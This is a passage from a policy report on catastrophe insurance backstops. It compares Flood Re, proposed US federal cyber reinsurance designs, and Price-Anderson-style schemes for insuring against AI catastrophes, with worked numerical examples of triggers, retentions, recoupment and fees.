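| F | £541 | £558 |
| G | £720 | £744 |
| H (most expensive homes) | £1,613 | £1,667 |

Flood Re's price does not depend on a house's flood risk. Suppose one house in council tax band C floods every ten years on average and another every hundred years, and each flood costs £50,000. Their expected losses are £5,000 and £500 a year, but Flood Re charges £252 for both. If the first owner installs flood doors and raised sockets that halve the damage, expected claims fall by £2,500 a year, but the price stays at £252. Flood Re keeps the whole saving, and the owner benefits only from less disruption when the house floods.

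Tax bands were meant to direct help to people with modest homes, but have done so imperfectly. According to Flood Re's *Our future*, Flood Re spent more on repairs in bands G and H than in A and B in three of the last four years.

Flood Re has two features that limit the damage from its low prices. It excludes homes built since the start of 2009, so a developer can't rely on it to sell new houses in a flood plain. The minister said that covering these newer homes would be inconsistent with planning policy. The scheme is also due to end in 2039, when prices should reflect risk.

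These rules exclude many leaseholders and private landlords from the scheme, as Propertymark's *Flood Re reforms will reshape premiums and reward resilient homes* points out, along with anyone who unknowingly bought a new house on land that floods.

### Whether Flood Re has led people to protect their homes

After a flood, insurers normally restore a house to its previous condition, so the next flood does the same damage. Under Flood Re's Build Back Better scheme, which is voluntary for insurers, an insurer can add up to £10,000 to a claim for improvements such as water-resistant materials.

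No official review appears to measure whether Flood Re has led households to protect their homes, but its own plans suggest that the incentives have been weak. On its tenth anniversary, in July 2026, Flood Re (2026) announced discounts for resilient homes and certificates that rate how well a home would withstand a flood. It will also reimburse insurers less for each claim if they don't offer Build Back Better. Most of these changes start in 2028, according to a ministerial statement in Westminster Brief's *Flood Insurance*. The scheme is due to close 11 years later.

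Flood Re is due to end in 2039, which may be too soon. If many homes still flood often by then, their owners will face much higher premiums all at once, and the government will come under pressure to extend the scheme. Congress gave way to similar pressure in 2014, two years after voting to end the National Flood Insurance Program's discounts.

### What carries over to cyber insurance

A cyber scheme could avoid the American program's worst mistake by charging according to risk from the start. Raising prices later is harder, because customers come to depend on low prices and some will drop their cover. Small firms might need help with the cost, since few buy cyber insurance now. Gourevitch and colleagues suggest using general taxes to pay part of poor households' flood premiums. Helping small firms in the same way would not change the price itself or any discount for better security.

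The building rules suggest that conditions on cover work best for precautions that are cheap to include at the start. In cyber insurance, that would favor requirements for software makers and cloud providers over requirements for each of their customers. A government could refuse to back losses from a cloud failure unless the provider met a security standard, much as FEMA insures only in communities that adopt its rules. The government would then face the same problem FEMA has with suspending communities, because punishing one careless provider would leave all its customers without cover for its failures.

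Security controls would be harder to enforce than house elevation, because a company can switch them off the day after an inspection. A raised house stays raised, and an inspector can see it from the street.

Flood Re's cutoff date would also be hard to apply to cyber and AI insurance. It works for houses because they last for generations and their construction dates are known. Companies replace their systems every few years, so a discount only for old systems would reward companies that delayed replacing them.

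The biggest difference between flood and cyber risk is that attackers adapt to defenses and floods do not. FEMA can use decades of claims to estimate how much raising a house reduces losses, then apply that estimate for years. A security control that halves cyber losses this year may achieve little once attackers learn to get around it. FEMA often takes three to five years or more to update a flood map. If a cyber insurer took that long to revise its prices, they would be based on attacks no longer in use.

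Floods are also local, so when a hurricane strikes Louisiana, FEMA still collects premiums from homeowners in Ohio who have no claims. Even so, one bad season left the program with a debt it still hasn't repaid after two decades. Correlated cyber losses can spread across regions, so a cyber scheme that relied on its own policyholders to repay the Treasury could be left with a similar debt after its first large loss.

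## The proposal for a US federal cyber reinsurance programme

The United States has no backstop for large cyber losses unless terrorists cause them. Federal officials have studied the idea since 2022 without reaching a decision. The most detailed design, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), would share insurers' losses when one incident causes huge claims on policies that companies already hold. A rival design would pay for attacks that insurers exclude as war. State regulators and insurers' associations do not yet see a need for either.

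### The official record since 2022

GAO's 2022 report *Cyber Insurance* recommended that the Federal Insurance Office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly assess whether catastrophic attacks on critical infrastructure justified a federal insurance response. Both agencies agreed. They told GAO they lacked the data, but GAO found that they had not worked out what data they needed. Studies that CISA reviewed estimated the cost of a single hypothetical event at between $2.8 billion and $1 trillion. If Congress created a scheme, GAO wanted it to have clear criteria for coverage, specific security requirements and dedicated funding.

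The Treasury asked for public comments in September 2022 and received 55 responses. The following year, the White House argued in its National Cybersecurity Strategy that designing a response before a catastrophe "could provide certainty to markets and make the nation more resilient". *If Cyber Is Uninsurable, the United States Has a Major Strategy Problem* objects that the strategy relies on an industry that is short of capital and still uncomfortable with systemic losses.

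In November 2023 Graham Steele, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions, discussed whether catastrophic cyber risk warranted a federal response at a conference held by the Federal Insurance Office and New York University (*Remarks by Assistant Secretary Graham Steele at the Federal Insurance Office*). He said the answer looked like "it depends", because a poorly designed program could shift too much risk to the government and weaken firms' incentives, but he thought the question deserved more work. He tentatively concluded that any federal response should deal only with catastrophic losses, since the private market for ordinary ones was growing.

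Progress then slowed. The Treasury told GAO in March 2024 that it had finished an initial assessment and would explore what form a response should take, and it held another conference that May. Its questions had narrowed two years later, when all three cyber questions in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), a request for comments, concerned terrorism. In the report that followed in June, the Treasury acknowledged a possible gap in cover for catastrophic cyber losses and promised to keep monitoring the market, but did not recommend a new program. As of April 2026, GAO still listed both of its recommendations as open, and the Treasury had given it no date for finishing the assessment.

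### The FDD design

Nick Leiserson set out the design in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2025). He starts from accumulation risk, which neither reinsurers nor the government can diversify away any better than insurers can. But the government can absorb a much larger loss and collect the money afterwards.

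Leiserson would replace the terrorism act's certification with a loss threshold. As a first approximation, he suggests insured losses equal to 50% of the whole market's annual premiums. American cyber premiums were about $9.1 billion in 2024, so the threshold would have been about $4.6 billion. Nobody would have to establish who the attackers were or what they wanted, and accidents could also qualify. The CrowdStrike outage would have fallen well short, since even the highest estimate of its insured cost worldwide was $1.5 billion. In the Treasury's simulation of self-spreading ransomware, the annual probability of losses reaching half of the portfolio's premiums was between 1% and 2%.

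The losses must come from a single incident, because Leiserson wants insurers to bear the losses themselves when careless customers suffer separate ransomware attacks in the same year. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' May 2026 comment to the Treasury is less precise, calling for an "industry-wide aggregate loss trigger". If that means all losses in a year, a 50% trigger would be far too low. Claims in 2020 came to 72.8% of premiums, so ordinary ransomware would have set off the backstop.

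Once an incident met the trigger, each insurer would pay its retention and a share of the remaining losses, such as 10% in Leiserson's example. He would let the Treasury set these figures by regulation, because the market is small and changing. The scheme would also have a cap, perhaps a multiple of average premiums over the previous five years. It would not cover an event of $50 billion or more, which Congress would have to address separately. The government would recover its payments through surcharges on cyber policies, spread over many years. Joining would be voluntary, but participating insurers would have to share anonymized data on claims and on their customers' security.

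The hardest part to write is the definition of an incident. After researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, in 2021, many unconnected attackers exploited it. WannaCry and NotPetya were separate attacks that relied partly on the same leaked tool. Suppose one gang uses a new flaw to cause $3 billion of insured losses, and copycats cause another $3 billion. With a trigger and industry retention of $4.5 billion each and 10% coinsurance, the government pays $1.35 billion if this is one incident and nothing if it is two. Leiserson doubts that a written definition could settle such cases and proposes that a small board of cybersecurity and insurance experts decide which claims belong together. The board would not need to attribute the attacks, but insurers would not know beforehand how it would rule.

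### Whether to cover what insurers exclude

Leiserson would have the government back only the kinds of loss that cyber policies already cover. He reasons that insurers think they can estimate these losses, though with wide margins of error, and that a backstop reduces the cost of being wrong. They do not think they can estimate losses from war at all, so if the government made them cover it, they would have no basis for setting a premium or deciding what security to demand. He would rather the government sold war cover itself, or paid for the damage out of general taxes, as it might after a missile strike.

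Business Executives for National Security (BENS), a nonprofit, reaches the opposite conclusion in its 2024 paper, *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop*. The paper proposes a pool modeled on Britain's Pool Re to cover the attacks that war exclusions leave uninsured. It cites a warning from American and allied intelligence agencies that Chinese government hackers had broken into critical infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a crisis.

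| | FDD | BENS |
|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Those that cyber policies already cover | Those that war exclusions remove |
| Who decides | An expert board, once losses from one incident are large enough | The government, by declaring a covered attack |
| Source of money | Surcharges after a payout | A pool that insurers fund, then a Treasury guarantee that they repay |
| Security conditions | None | A minimum standard based on a federal framework |

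The two schemes would hardly overlap. Only the FDD scheme could pay if a faulty security update caused ten times the insured losses of the CrowdStrike outage. Only the BENS pool could pay if China shut down American ports and power stations during a war over Taiwan, because the policies behind the FDD scheme would exclude the loss. The FDD scheme is meant to make existing cyber insurance cheaper and more plentiful, whereas the BENS pool would create cover that hardly anyone can buy now.

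Insurance Insider's *Stringent event wordings could reduce 1-in-100 year US cyber loss* reports a CyberCube estimate that strict policy wordings could cut insurers' 1-in-100-year US loss by 55% to 65%. A reinsurance scheme that follows existing policies would therefore cover less whenever insurers tightened their exclusions. Leiserson would limit this by admitting only insurers with narrow exclusions, such as war exclusions that apply only to major combat between states within a clear geographic boundary. Insurers at Lloyd's could have difficulty meeting that condition, because they must also exclude some crippling state attacks outside a war.

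BENS says the government would need to establish only that a large enough attack had occurred, not reveal who was behind it. But if the pool pays only for losses that war exclusions remove from coverage, someone must decide whether an exclusion applies, which usually depends on whether a state was responsible. An insurer would have a strong incentive to call an expensive attack an act of war, because the pool would then pay instead of the insurer.

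RAND's *Insuring Catastrophic Cyber Risk*, published in June 2025, eight days before Leiserson's paper, takes a more cautious position. Livesay (2025), in *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*, reports its finding that the limits of the private market are "sufficient justification for exploring the options for federal support". RAND also proposed a federal repository of cyber incident data as part of developing a backstop. The repository would be useful even if Congress never created the backstop.

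### A hypothetical $30 billion event

Suppose one piece of malware causes $30 billion of insured losses on American cyber policies. The figures here are illustrative, not a forecast or proposal. Annual premiums are $9 billion, and the trigger and the insurers' combined retention are each half of that, $4.5 billion. Insurers also pay 10% of the $25.5 billion above the retention, which brings their total to $7.05 billion, and the government pays the other $22.95 billion. The other rows of the table change one term at a time.

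| Terms (billions of dollars) | Insurers pay | Government pays | Policyholders go unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and retention 4.5, coinsurance 10% | 7.05 | 22.95 | 0 |
| Retention doubled to 9 | 11.10 | 18.90 | 0 |
| Coinsurance doubled to 20% | 9.60 | 20.40 | 0 |
| Insured losses capped at 20 | 6.05 | 13.95 | 10 |
| Trigger raised to 35 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the retention makes insurers bear all losses between $4.5 billion and $9 billion, which gives them a full incentive to prevent those losses. Doubling the coinsurance gives a weaker incentive but covers larger losses too, because insurers save 20 cents instead of 10 for every dollar of loss they prevent, however large the event. A cap like the one in the terrorism act limits the government's cost by leaving a third of customers' claims unpaid. It also removes insurers' incentive to prevent losses above the cap.

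If the trigger is set far above the retention, a slightly larger total loss can sharply reduce what insurers pay. With a $35 billion trigger, insurers would pay almost all of a loss just below that amount but only about $7.6 billion of a loss just above it. When losses fell just short of the trigger, the expert board would face strong pressure to count a few more claims as part of the incident.

Leiserson suggests the terrorism act's deductibles as a starting point for discussion. These total $58.7 billion across the industry, almost twice the loss in this example, because they are based on premiums from many kinds of commercial insurance. Deductibles set at 20% of cyber premiums alone would total only $1.8 billion.

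Recoupment is the weakest part of the plan. Recovering $22.95 billion over ten years would take almost $2.3 billion a year before interest, which would require a surcharge of about 25% on cyber policies. If surcharges were limited to 3%, as they are for the Treasury's optional recoupment after a terrorist attack, the government would collect only $270 million a year. Interest at 4% would be more than $900 million, so the debt would grow every year. FDD's claim that the scheme would pose no risk to taxpayers is wrong unless the cyber insurance market grows enormously or other policyholders help pay. If the surcharge applied to all of the roughly $290 billion of premiums that the terrorism act covers, it would be only 0.8% over the same ten years, but companies buying fire or liability insurance would pay most of it.

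The potential benefit is also large. If insurers now held capital against the government's $22.95 billion share and paid investors 5% a year for it, the backstop would save them about $1.15 billion a year, nearly 13% of premiums. If the event had a 1% chance each year, the government's expected cost would be about $230 million a year. It could charge insurers that amount and still leave them much better off. But insurers may hold far less capital than that against cyber losses, in which case the backstop would save them less and would mainly prevent some of them from failing.

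### The case against a federal scheme

The strongest argument against acting now is that companies can buy cyber insurance. NAIC (2026), the association of state insurance regulators, told the Treasury that the market has no shortage comparable to that of terrorism cover after September 11. Domestic insurers sold 4.3 million cyber policies in 2024. American premiums rose by almost 11% in 2025 because insurers sold more policies, according to figures from Fitch, a rating agency, cited by the Federal Insurance Office, although Leiserson's paper describes a market whose growth had stalled. Even in 2022, after the worst of the ransomware losses, operators of critical infrastructure told GAO they had found cover without difficulty.

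Two insurers' associations, NAMIC and APCIA, also opposed a cyber scheme or called it premature. APCIA conceded that systemic events are hard to model and insure, but said private solutions were developing. Insurers rarely turn down federal protection, so their opposition deserves some weight. They may also fear that Congress would attach conditions to a cyber scheme, or that a dispute over it would delay renewal of the terrorism act.

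Private capital is also entering the market. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) reports that the supply of cyber reinsurance exceeds demand. In January 2026, risk-adjusted prices fell by 32% for non-proportional cyber reinsurance, which includes the excess-of-loss kind that a federal scheme would most resemble. Beazley and Chubb issued new cyber catastrophe bonds in December 2025, and the reinsurer Hannover Re issued one for cloud outages in March 2026. R Street (2016), a think tank that favors free markets, asked whether a federal facility would displace private capacity. Displacement would be more likely if the backstop charged nothing in advance.

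Supporters answer that a healthy market for ordinary losses is little evidence that it could cover a catastrophe. They have a point, because reinsurers may be competing hard to cover $1 billion or $2 billion of losses without being willing to cover $30 billion. The broker Marsh told the Treasury that insured losses were only 1% of the economic cost of cyber incidents. But most of the uninsured cost falls on companies with too little insurance or none, and a backstop would help them only if it made cover cheap enough for them to buy more. A high retention would meet much of the objection about private capital, especially if the Treasury raised the retention as reinsurers offered more cover. The falling prices are a good reason to start the federal layer well above $4.5 billion.

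Supporters also argue that the government will pay anyway. GAO notes that no federal insurance existed for income that businesses lost in a pandemic, yet Congress and the administration spent trillions of dollars on the response to COVID-19. Leiserson expects a similar rescue after a cyber catastrophe, with no plan for recovering the money. This is the best argument for creating a scheme in advance, but it fits his own design poorly, because he would leave events of $50 billion or more to Congress, and an unplanned rescue is most likely in those events.

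Some commenters want federal help, but not through the terrorism act. AEGIS, a mutual insurer of utilities, wrote that the act is not well suited to cyber losses in general, and BOMA, which represents owners of commercial buildings, preferred a separate law. The American Academy of Actuaries would instead amend the existing program. It suggested a standard for cyberattacks that does not require identifying the attackers. It also suggested extending the program to the professional liability policies that many technology companies buy. Those companies may produce the largest combined losses in a cyber catastrophe.

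### Minimum security controls

GAO warned that, without security requirements, some policyholders might rely on federal help instead of investing in protection. BENS would make the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework the minimum standard for access to its pool. But BENS itself says the framework does not prescribe specific actions, so someone would have to turn it into a test that a company could pass or fail.

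Checking policyholders' security would be expensive. Domestic insurers collected $7.08 billion in premiums on 4.3 million cyber policies in 2024, an average of about $1,650 each. One incident responder priced a reasonable security assessment at £15,000, or roughly $20,000, which is about twelve times the average premium. Assessing one policyholder in a hundred would cost $860 million a year. The government could limit full inspections to the largest companies and accept questionnaires from the rest, but questionnaires are unreliable.

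Insurers could also check after an attack and refuse to pay customers who had not done what they promised. This would be much cheaper, because they would only have to check companies that made claims. Leiserson says insurers have not done this because they fear losing customers or court cases. A company that had misunderstood one question might also not find out that it had no cover until after an attack. Small firms without security staff, and hospitals and schools that run old equipment, would be the most likely to fail either kind of check.

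Leiserson opposes mandatory controls for a different reason. He wants an insurer that believes multi-factor authentication is overrated to be free to act on that belief, so that everyone can learn from its profits or losses whether it was right. He also fears that insurers would stay out of a scheme that dictated their terms. He argues that an insurer that neglected patching, segmented networks and backups would go bankrupt long before a catastrophe, because these controls protect against ordinary ransomware as well as against something like NotPetya.

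That argument works for malware but not for dependence on a shared supplier. An insurer could choose careful customers and pay few ransomware claims, even if most of those customers used the same cloud provider. Its results would look excellent until that provider failed. The experiment Leiserson wants is also less instructive when the government pays 90% of the largest losses, because the insurer then bears little of the cost of being wrong.

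### Risk-based charges

Leiserson prefers recoupment to an annual charge because nobody has enough data to set the charge accurately. But a surcharge after the event treats careful and careless insurers alike. It also gives insurers a reason to leave the scheme once the surcharge begins, and new competitors could stay out and undercut the insurers that remain. He suggests making participation compulsory after a payout.

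A charge for the reinsurance could reward insurers for spreading their risk even if the charge were inaccurate. Suppose a cloud provider has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs insurers a tenth of the limits they have sold to its customers. One insurer has sold those customers $20 billion of limits and another $5 billion, so they would lose $2 billion and $500 million. If each insurer bears the first $500 million of its losses and the government pays 90% of the rest, the government's expected cost is $13.5 million a year for the first insurer and nothing for the second. The true chance of failure might be 0.5% or 3%, but the first insurer should pay more in either case.

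The Federal Insurance Office could collect the figures through its annual survey of insurers, and auditors could check a sample against policy records. Insurers would first have to find out which suppliers their customers depend on, including the suppliers' own suppliers. They would probably pass the charge on to these customers. A large bank could respond by arranging a second cloud provider, but a small firm whose accounting software runs on only one would pay more and might drop its insurance.

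### Data sharing and coinsurance

Apart from the limits on exclusions, FDD's main condition for insurers is that they share data. Insurers would ask customers standard questions about security, then give the anonymized answers to the government or a nonprofit, along with claims data. Researchers could then see which controls reduce losses. Data sharing would cost little compared with inspections and would not directly shut any company out, although insurers might use the results to turn away customers with poor security.

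Sharing data does not by itself reduce moral hazard, because a company loses nothing by reporting bad security unless its insurer responds. Companies' reports would also need checking. Investigators could compare them with what they find after an attack, but this would check only the companies that had been attacked, and lawyers often discourage investigators from writing such findings down. The database would also need strong protection, because attackers could use it to learn which weaknesses are common.

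Coinsurance is the easiest safeguard to enforce, because the Treasury needs only to check what insurers paid, without anyone inspecting customers' computers. But a 10% share gives insurers little incentive to reward better security. The firm in the earlier examples needs a discount of more than $50,000 before it will buy security that prevents $90,000 of expected claims. If all those claims fell in the layer that the government shares, the insurer could afford that discount only if its own share exceeded about 56%. In practice, the incentive would be stronger, because the same security also prevents ordinary losses, which insurers bear in full. It would be weakest for precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as a second cloud provider.

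Insurers can also pass their coinsurance on to private reinsurers, which would pay almost half of it in the Treasury's Ashburn scenario. Those reinsurers would then have a reason to demand better security, but they are further from the customer. Raising the coinsurance to 50% would restore much of insurers' incentive to demand better security but remove much of their protection, and small insurers might respond by selling less cover. A higher retention combined with a charge for concentration would probably encourage precautions more than coinsurance alone.

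### The renewal of the terrorism act

Leiserson wanted Congress to create the cyber scheme as a separate programme in the law renewing the terrorism act. He thought the responsible committees were unlikely to return to the subject this decade if they missed that chance. The House bill appears not to include such a programme. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, it largely keeps the structure of the 2019 law. It would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The Treasury would have 30 days after an event to announce that it was considering certification and another 90 to decide. These deadlines would shorten the wait after a cyberattack by terrorists, but would do nothing for losses caused by criminals, foreign states or faulty software.

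## Proposals for a state backstop for AI catastrophe

Most proposals for a state backstop for AI catastrophe start from the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on compensation for American nuclear accidents. It requires reactor owners to buy private insurance, makes them share the cost of a larger accident, and leaves Congress to decide who pays for anything beyond that. Unlike the proposed cyber schemes, the AI proposals would mainly charge the few companies that build the most powerful models. Nobody has found a reliable way to set that charge, because no such disaster has ever happened.

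### The Price-Anderson Act

When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies, most utilities refused to build plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act limited their liability and gave the public an assured source of compensation up to that limit. A reactor's owner bears all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it must waive most of its legal defenses. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so there is little dispute over which policy pays.

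The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the layers for one accident:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | A pool of insurers | $500 million |
| Assessments after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge on the assessments | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
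| Anything above that | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | Not fixed |

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay $500 million. The owners would pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each reactor. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying their share would take two years.

The largest claims so far came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That was half of what the first layer then held. Adjusters also advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The act has a good record of paying small claims, but no accident has reached the second layer, so no one has yet had to collect its assessments.

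In the third layer, the act commits Congress only to consider further help for victims, and names no source of funds. Supporters of an AI backstop often describe this layer as the government's, but it does not give victims a backstop in the usual sense of a promise made before the event.

### Subsidy or mutual policing

Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because owners don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

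The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a major accident, which nobody knows well. Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion more than the industry has to pay. If the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 a year, the subsidy is worth about $840,000 a year to each reactor, and if it is 1 in 10,000, $8.4 million. The average premium for a site with one reactor is $1.1 million, so the subsidy could be smaller than the premium or several times as large. Supporters reply that the act gives victims faster and surer compensation than a lawsuit. They have a point, since an owner with unlimited liability would probably go bankrupt if it faced $100 billion of claims.

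The assessments might also make owners police one another. In the $5 billion accident, the owner of the failed reactor pays the same $47 million per reactor as every other owner. That does little to punish carelessness, but it gives the other owners a reason to worry about a careless one. American operators do watch each other closely through their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

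The assessments probably explain little of the policing. Trout attributes it to peer pressure, the threat of regulation and the industry's shared dependence on public trust. A utility-owned mutual insurer also requires its members to join the institute. The insurer covers the plants themselves, so it would lose money in many accidents too small to trigger an assessment.

### The judgment-proof problem

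Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. It would save the developer only $5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

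Compulsory insurance reduces this problem up to the limit of the policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Cristian Trout, takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, it finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, that small AI companies could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors to give them more money. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year, but by June 2026 it was running at $47 billion a year, according to a news report cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Even so, investors may not want to put money into a company that has just caused a catastrophe, and no company could pay for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

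Since the government would probably have to pay for a rescue anyway, Trout proposed in 2024 that it act as insurer of last resort and charge the companies that create the risk.

### A fee for each training run

Under this proposal, any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a federal insurance program and pay a fee for each training run. The threshold would also account for the efficiency of the algorithms, since better ones can get more from the same chips. The government would insure developers directly instead of reinsuring their insurers, so that the companies able to reduce the risk would pay the fee.

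An official agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely it was. If the agency put the harm at $500 billion and the experts put the chance of one training run causing the disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would equal the expected harm of $50 million.

The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their models but want low fees. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted.

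Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance is above or below 1 in 10,000. On average they predict that 20% will say "above", but 30% do. Each expert's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share for their answer. Those who said "above" score ln(30/20), or 0.41, and those who said "below" score ln(70/80), or −0.13.

Experts have an incentive to answer honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than other experts expect, so "above" looks like the better bet. This works only if the expert thinks most of the others are answering honestly too.

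Trout adds safeguards against developers lying. Independent experts would make up most of the panel, the payments for high scores would be large, and the program could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout also expects competition to stop developers from agreeing to understate the risk, since each gains when its rivals pay more. But that also gives each developer a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks.

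The program would spend part of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards research that helps the whole industry, though with so few developers, they could easily agree to back each other's projects.

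### Whether a survey can price an unseen disaster

The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards experts for honest answers, even if those answers are wrong. If most experts share a mistake, they can all answer honestly, earn good scores and set the wrong fee. An ordinary forecasting contest corrects shared mistakes over time by comparing forecasts with events, but nobody can do that for a disaster that has never occurred.

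Nuclear power had this problem in the 1970s. The leading government study put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 a year. A 1981 analysis found that insurers' premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 400, and later accident data showed that the insurers were closer, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. An honest survey of experts who trusted the government study would have produced a fee about fifty times too low. The example also suggests that insurers can do better than expected with little data. But premiums include a margin for uncertainty and profit, so the insurers may have been closer partly because they were cautious.

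The fee would also depend heavily on how the government combined the experts' answers. Suppose 90 experts put the chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1 in 100,000 and ten put it at 1 in 100. The fee would be $5 million using the median answer and about $500 million using the average, even if every expert answered honestly. Trout does not say which to use.

The proposed fee would also fail to reward safety precautions, though this weakness would be easier to fix. Trout criticizes the old nuclear fees for depending only on a plant's power output, but recommends a fee that depends on computing power. The sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so two developers who used the same amount would pay the same fee, even if only one took safety seriously. To fix this, the survey would have to ask about each developer's precautions.

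Trout says that existing studies of the method support the theory but that the method needs more testing. Those tests could show whether people answer honestly, but not whether their estimates of an unprecedented disaster are right. The survey might still be useful for ranking developers. If experts can tell which of two developers is more dangerous, charging that developer a higher fee improves its incentives even when both fees are wrong. The survey would be much less reliable for deciding how large a reserve the government needs.

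### The layered designs of 2026

In July 2026, Trout and 36 co-authors from insurers, AI companies and research institutes outlined a broader scheme in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would gain from a larger market. The report estimates that private insurers could cope with catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. It classes those above $50 billion, such as a biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure, as "societal-scale" risks that need other funding.

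Private insurers would provide the first layer of cover. A mutual owned by the leading developers would provide more, and catastrophe bonds could add some, though they supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market. If the company responsible for a disaster went bankrupt, the rest of the industry might have to pay the remaining claims. The government would cover losses above these layers. In return, it could require security measures and charge premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of what models can do, such as whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. Private insurers have no access to such tests, so this is the report's best answer to the objection that a government can't price risks that insurers can't.

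An industry layer would be harder to build for AI than for nuclear power because there are so few developers. If five of them had to supply $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times the maximum assessment on a reactor. If the one that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the others would owe $3.75 billion each. The bills would also arrive when developers might struggle to pay them. Trout and his co-authors warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage might cost the economy several trillion dollars, partly because investors would abandon AI. A mutual that collected money in advance would avoid relying on companies whose funding had just collapsed.

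One advantage of having few customers is that an insurer could inspect them thoroughly. It can't afford to inspect millions of small firms, but inspecting five developers at $10 million a year each would cost $50 million a year.

Leung and colleagues compared six ways to deal with the failure of a model that many companies use. They list them in the order they expect them to appear:

| Structure | How it helps | Main weakness |
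|---|---|---|
| Promises by AI providers to cover certain claims | Removes some uncertainty about legal costs, mainly in copyright cases | Providers won't accept unlimited liability |
| Companies using more than one provider | Makes their losses less correlated | The second provider must be able to take over in practice |
| Mutual pools of similar companies | Members bear ordinary losses and buy cover for larger ones | Works best where members have similar risks |
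| Reinsurance pool | Shares claims from one provider's failure among insurers | Hard to define who belongs |
| Catastrophe bonds | Bring in money from investors | No agreed measurement to trigger payment |
| Government backstop | Covers losses too large for private capital | Highest moral hazard, and politically difficult |

Leung and colleagues put the government last as a forecast, not a recommendation, because no AI disaster has yet forced it to act. Most existing backstops began after a disaster, but waiting for one means designing the scheme in a crisis.

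CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop now but phasing it in. A national database of AI incidents and a map of insurance exclusions would come first, since Congress can't sensibly set the terms without knowing which losses insurers refuse to cover. This order is sensible, but the database would help less with catastrophes than with ordinary claims, because thousands of reports of wrong refunds and invented citations are little use for estimating the chance of a $100 billion disaster.

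CSIS prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism act, citing *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which describes the act as a subsidy. This overstates the contrast, because the Treasury would have to recover most or all of its payments after many plausible attacks. A more important difference is that surcharges under the terrorism act fall on businesses that mostly can't prevent an attack, whereas nuclear assessments fall on the companies that run reactors.

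CSIS also argues that if AI turns out to be insurable without help, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". But a free guarantee can make companies less careful and discourage private reinsurers even if the government never pays a claim.

### Covering developers or the firms that use AI

Trout's proposed program would insure developers against the harm their models do to the public. A backstop like the one CSIS describes could also protect the insurers of ordinary firms that use a faulty model.

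Suppose a defect in a model has a 1% chance each year of costing its business customers $10 billion. The developer's contracts limit its liability to the $500 million that those customers paid in fees. A test costing $20 million a year would halve the chance and prevent $50 million of expected losses a year, but save the developer only $2.5 million in expected payments. A backstop for the customers' insurers would not change the developer's saving. If the government charged the developer the full expected loss of $100 million a year, and halved the charge if it ran the test, the developer would have a reason to run it.

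The developer would also lose business if its model failed, so its incentive is larger than the $2.5 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends concentrating on catastrophic harm to people who are not customers, since they can't take their business elsewhere. Its proposal would require only the leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each, and would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns.

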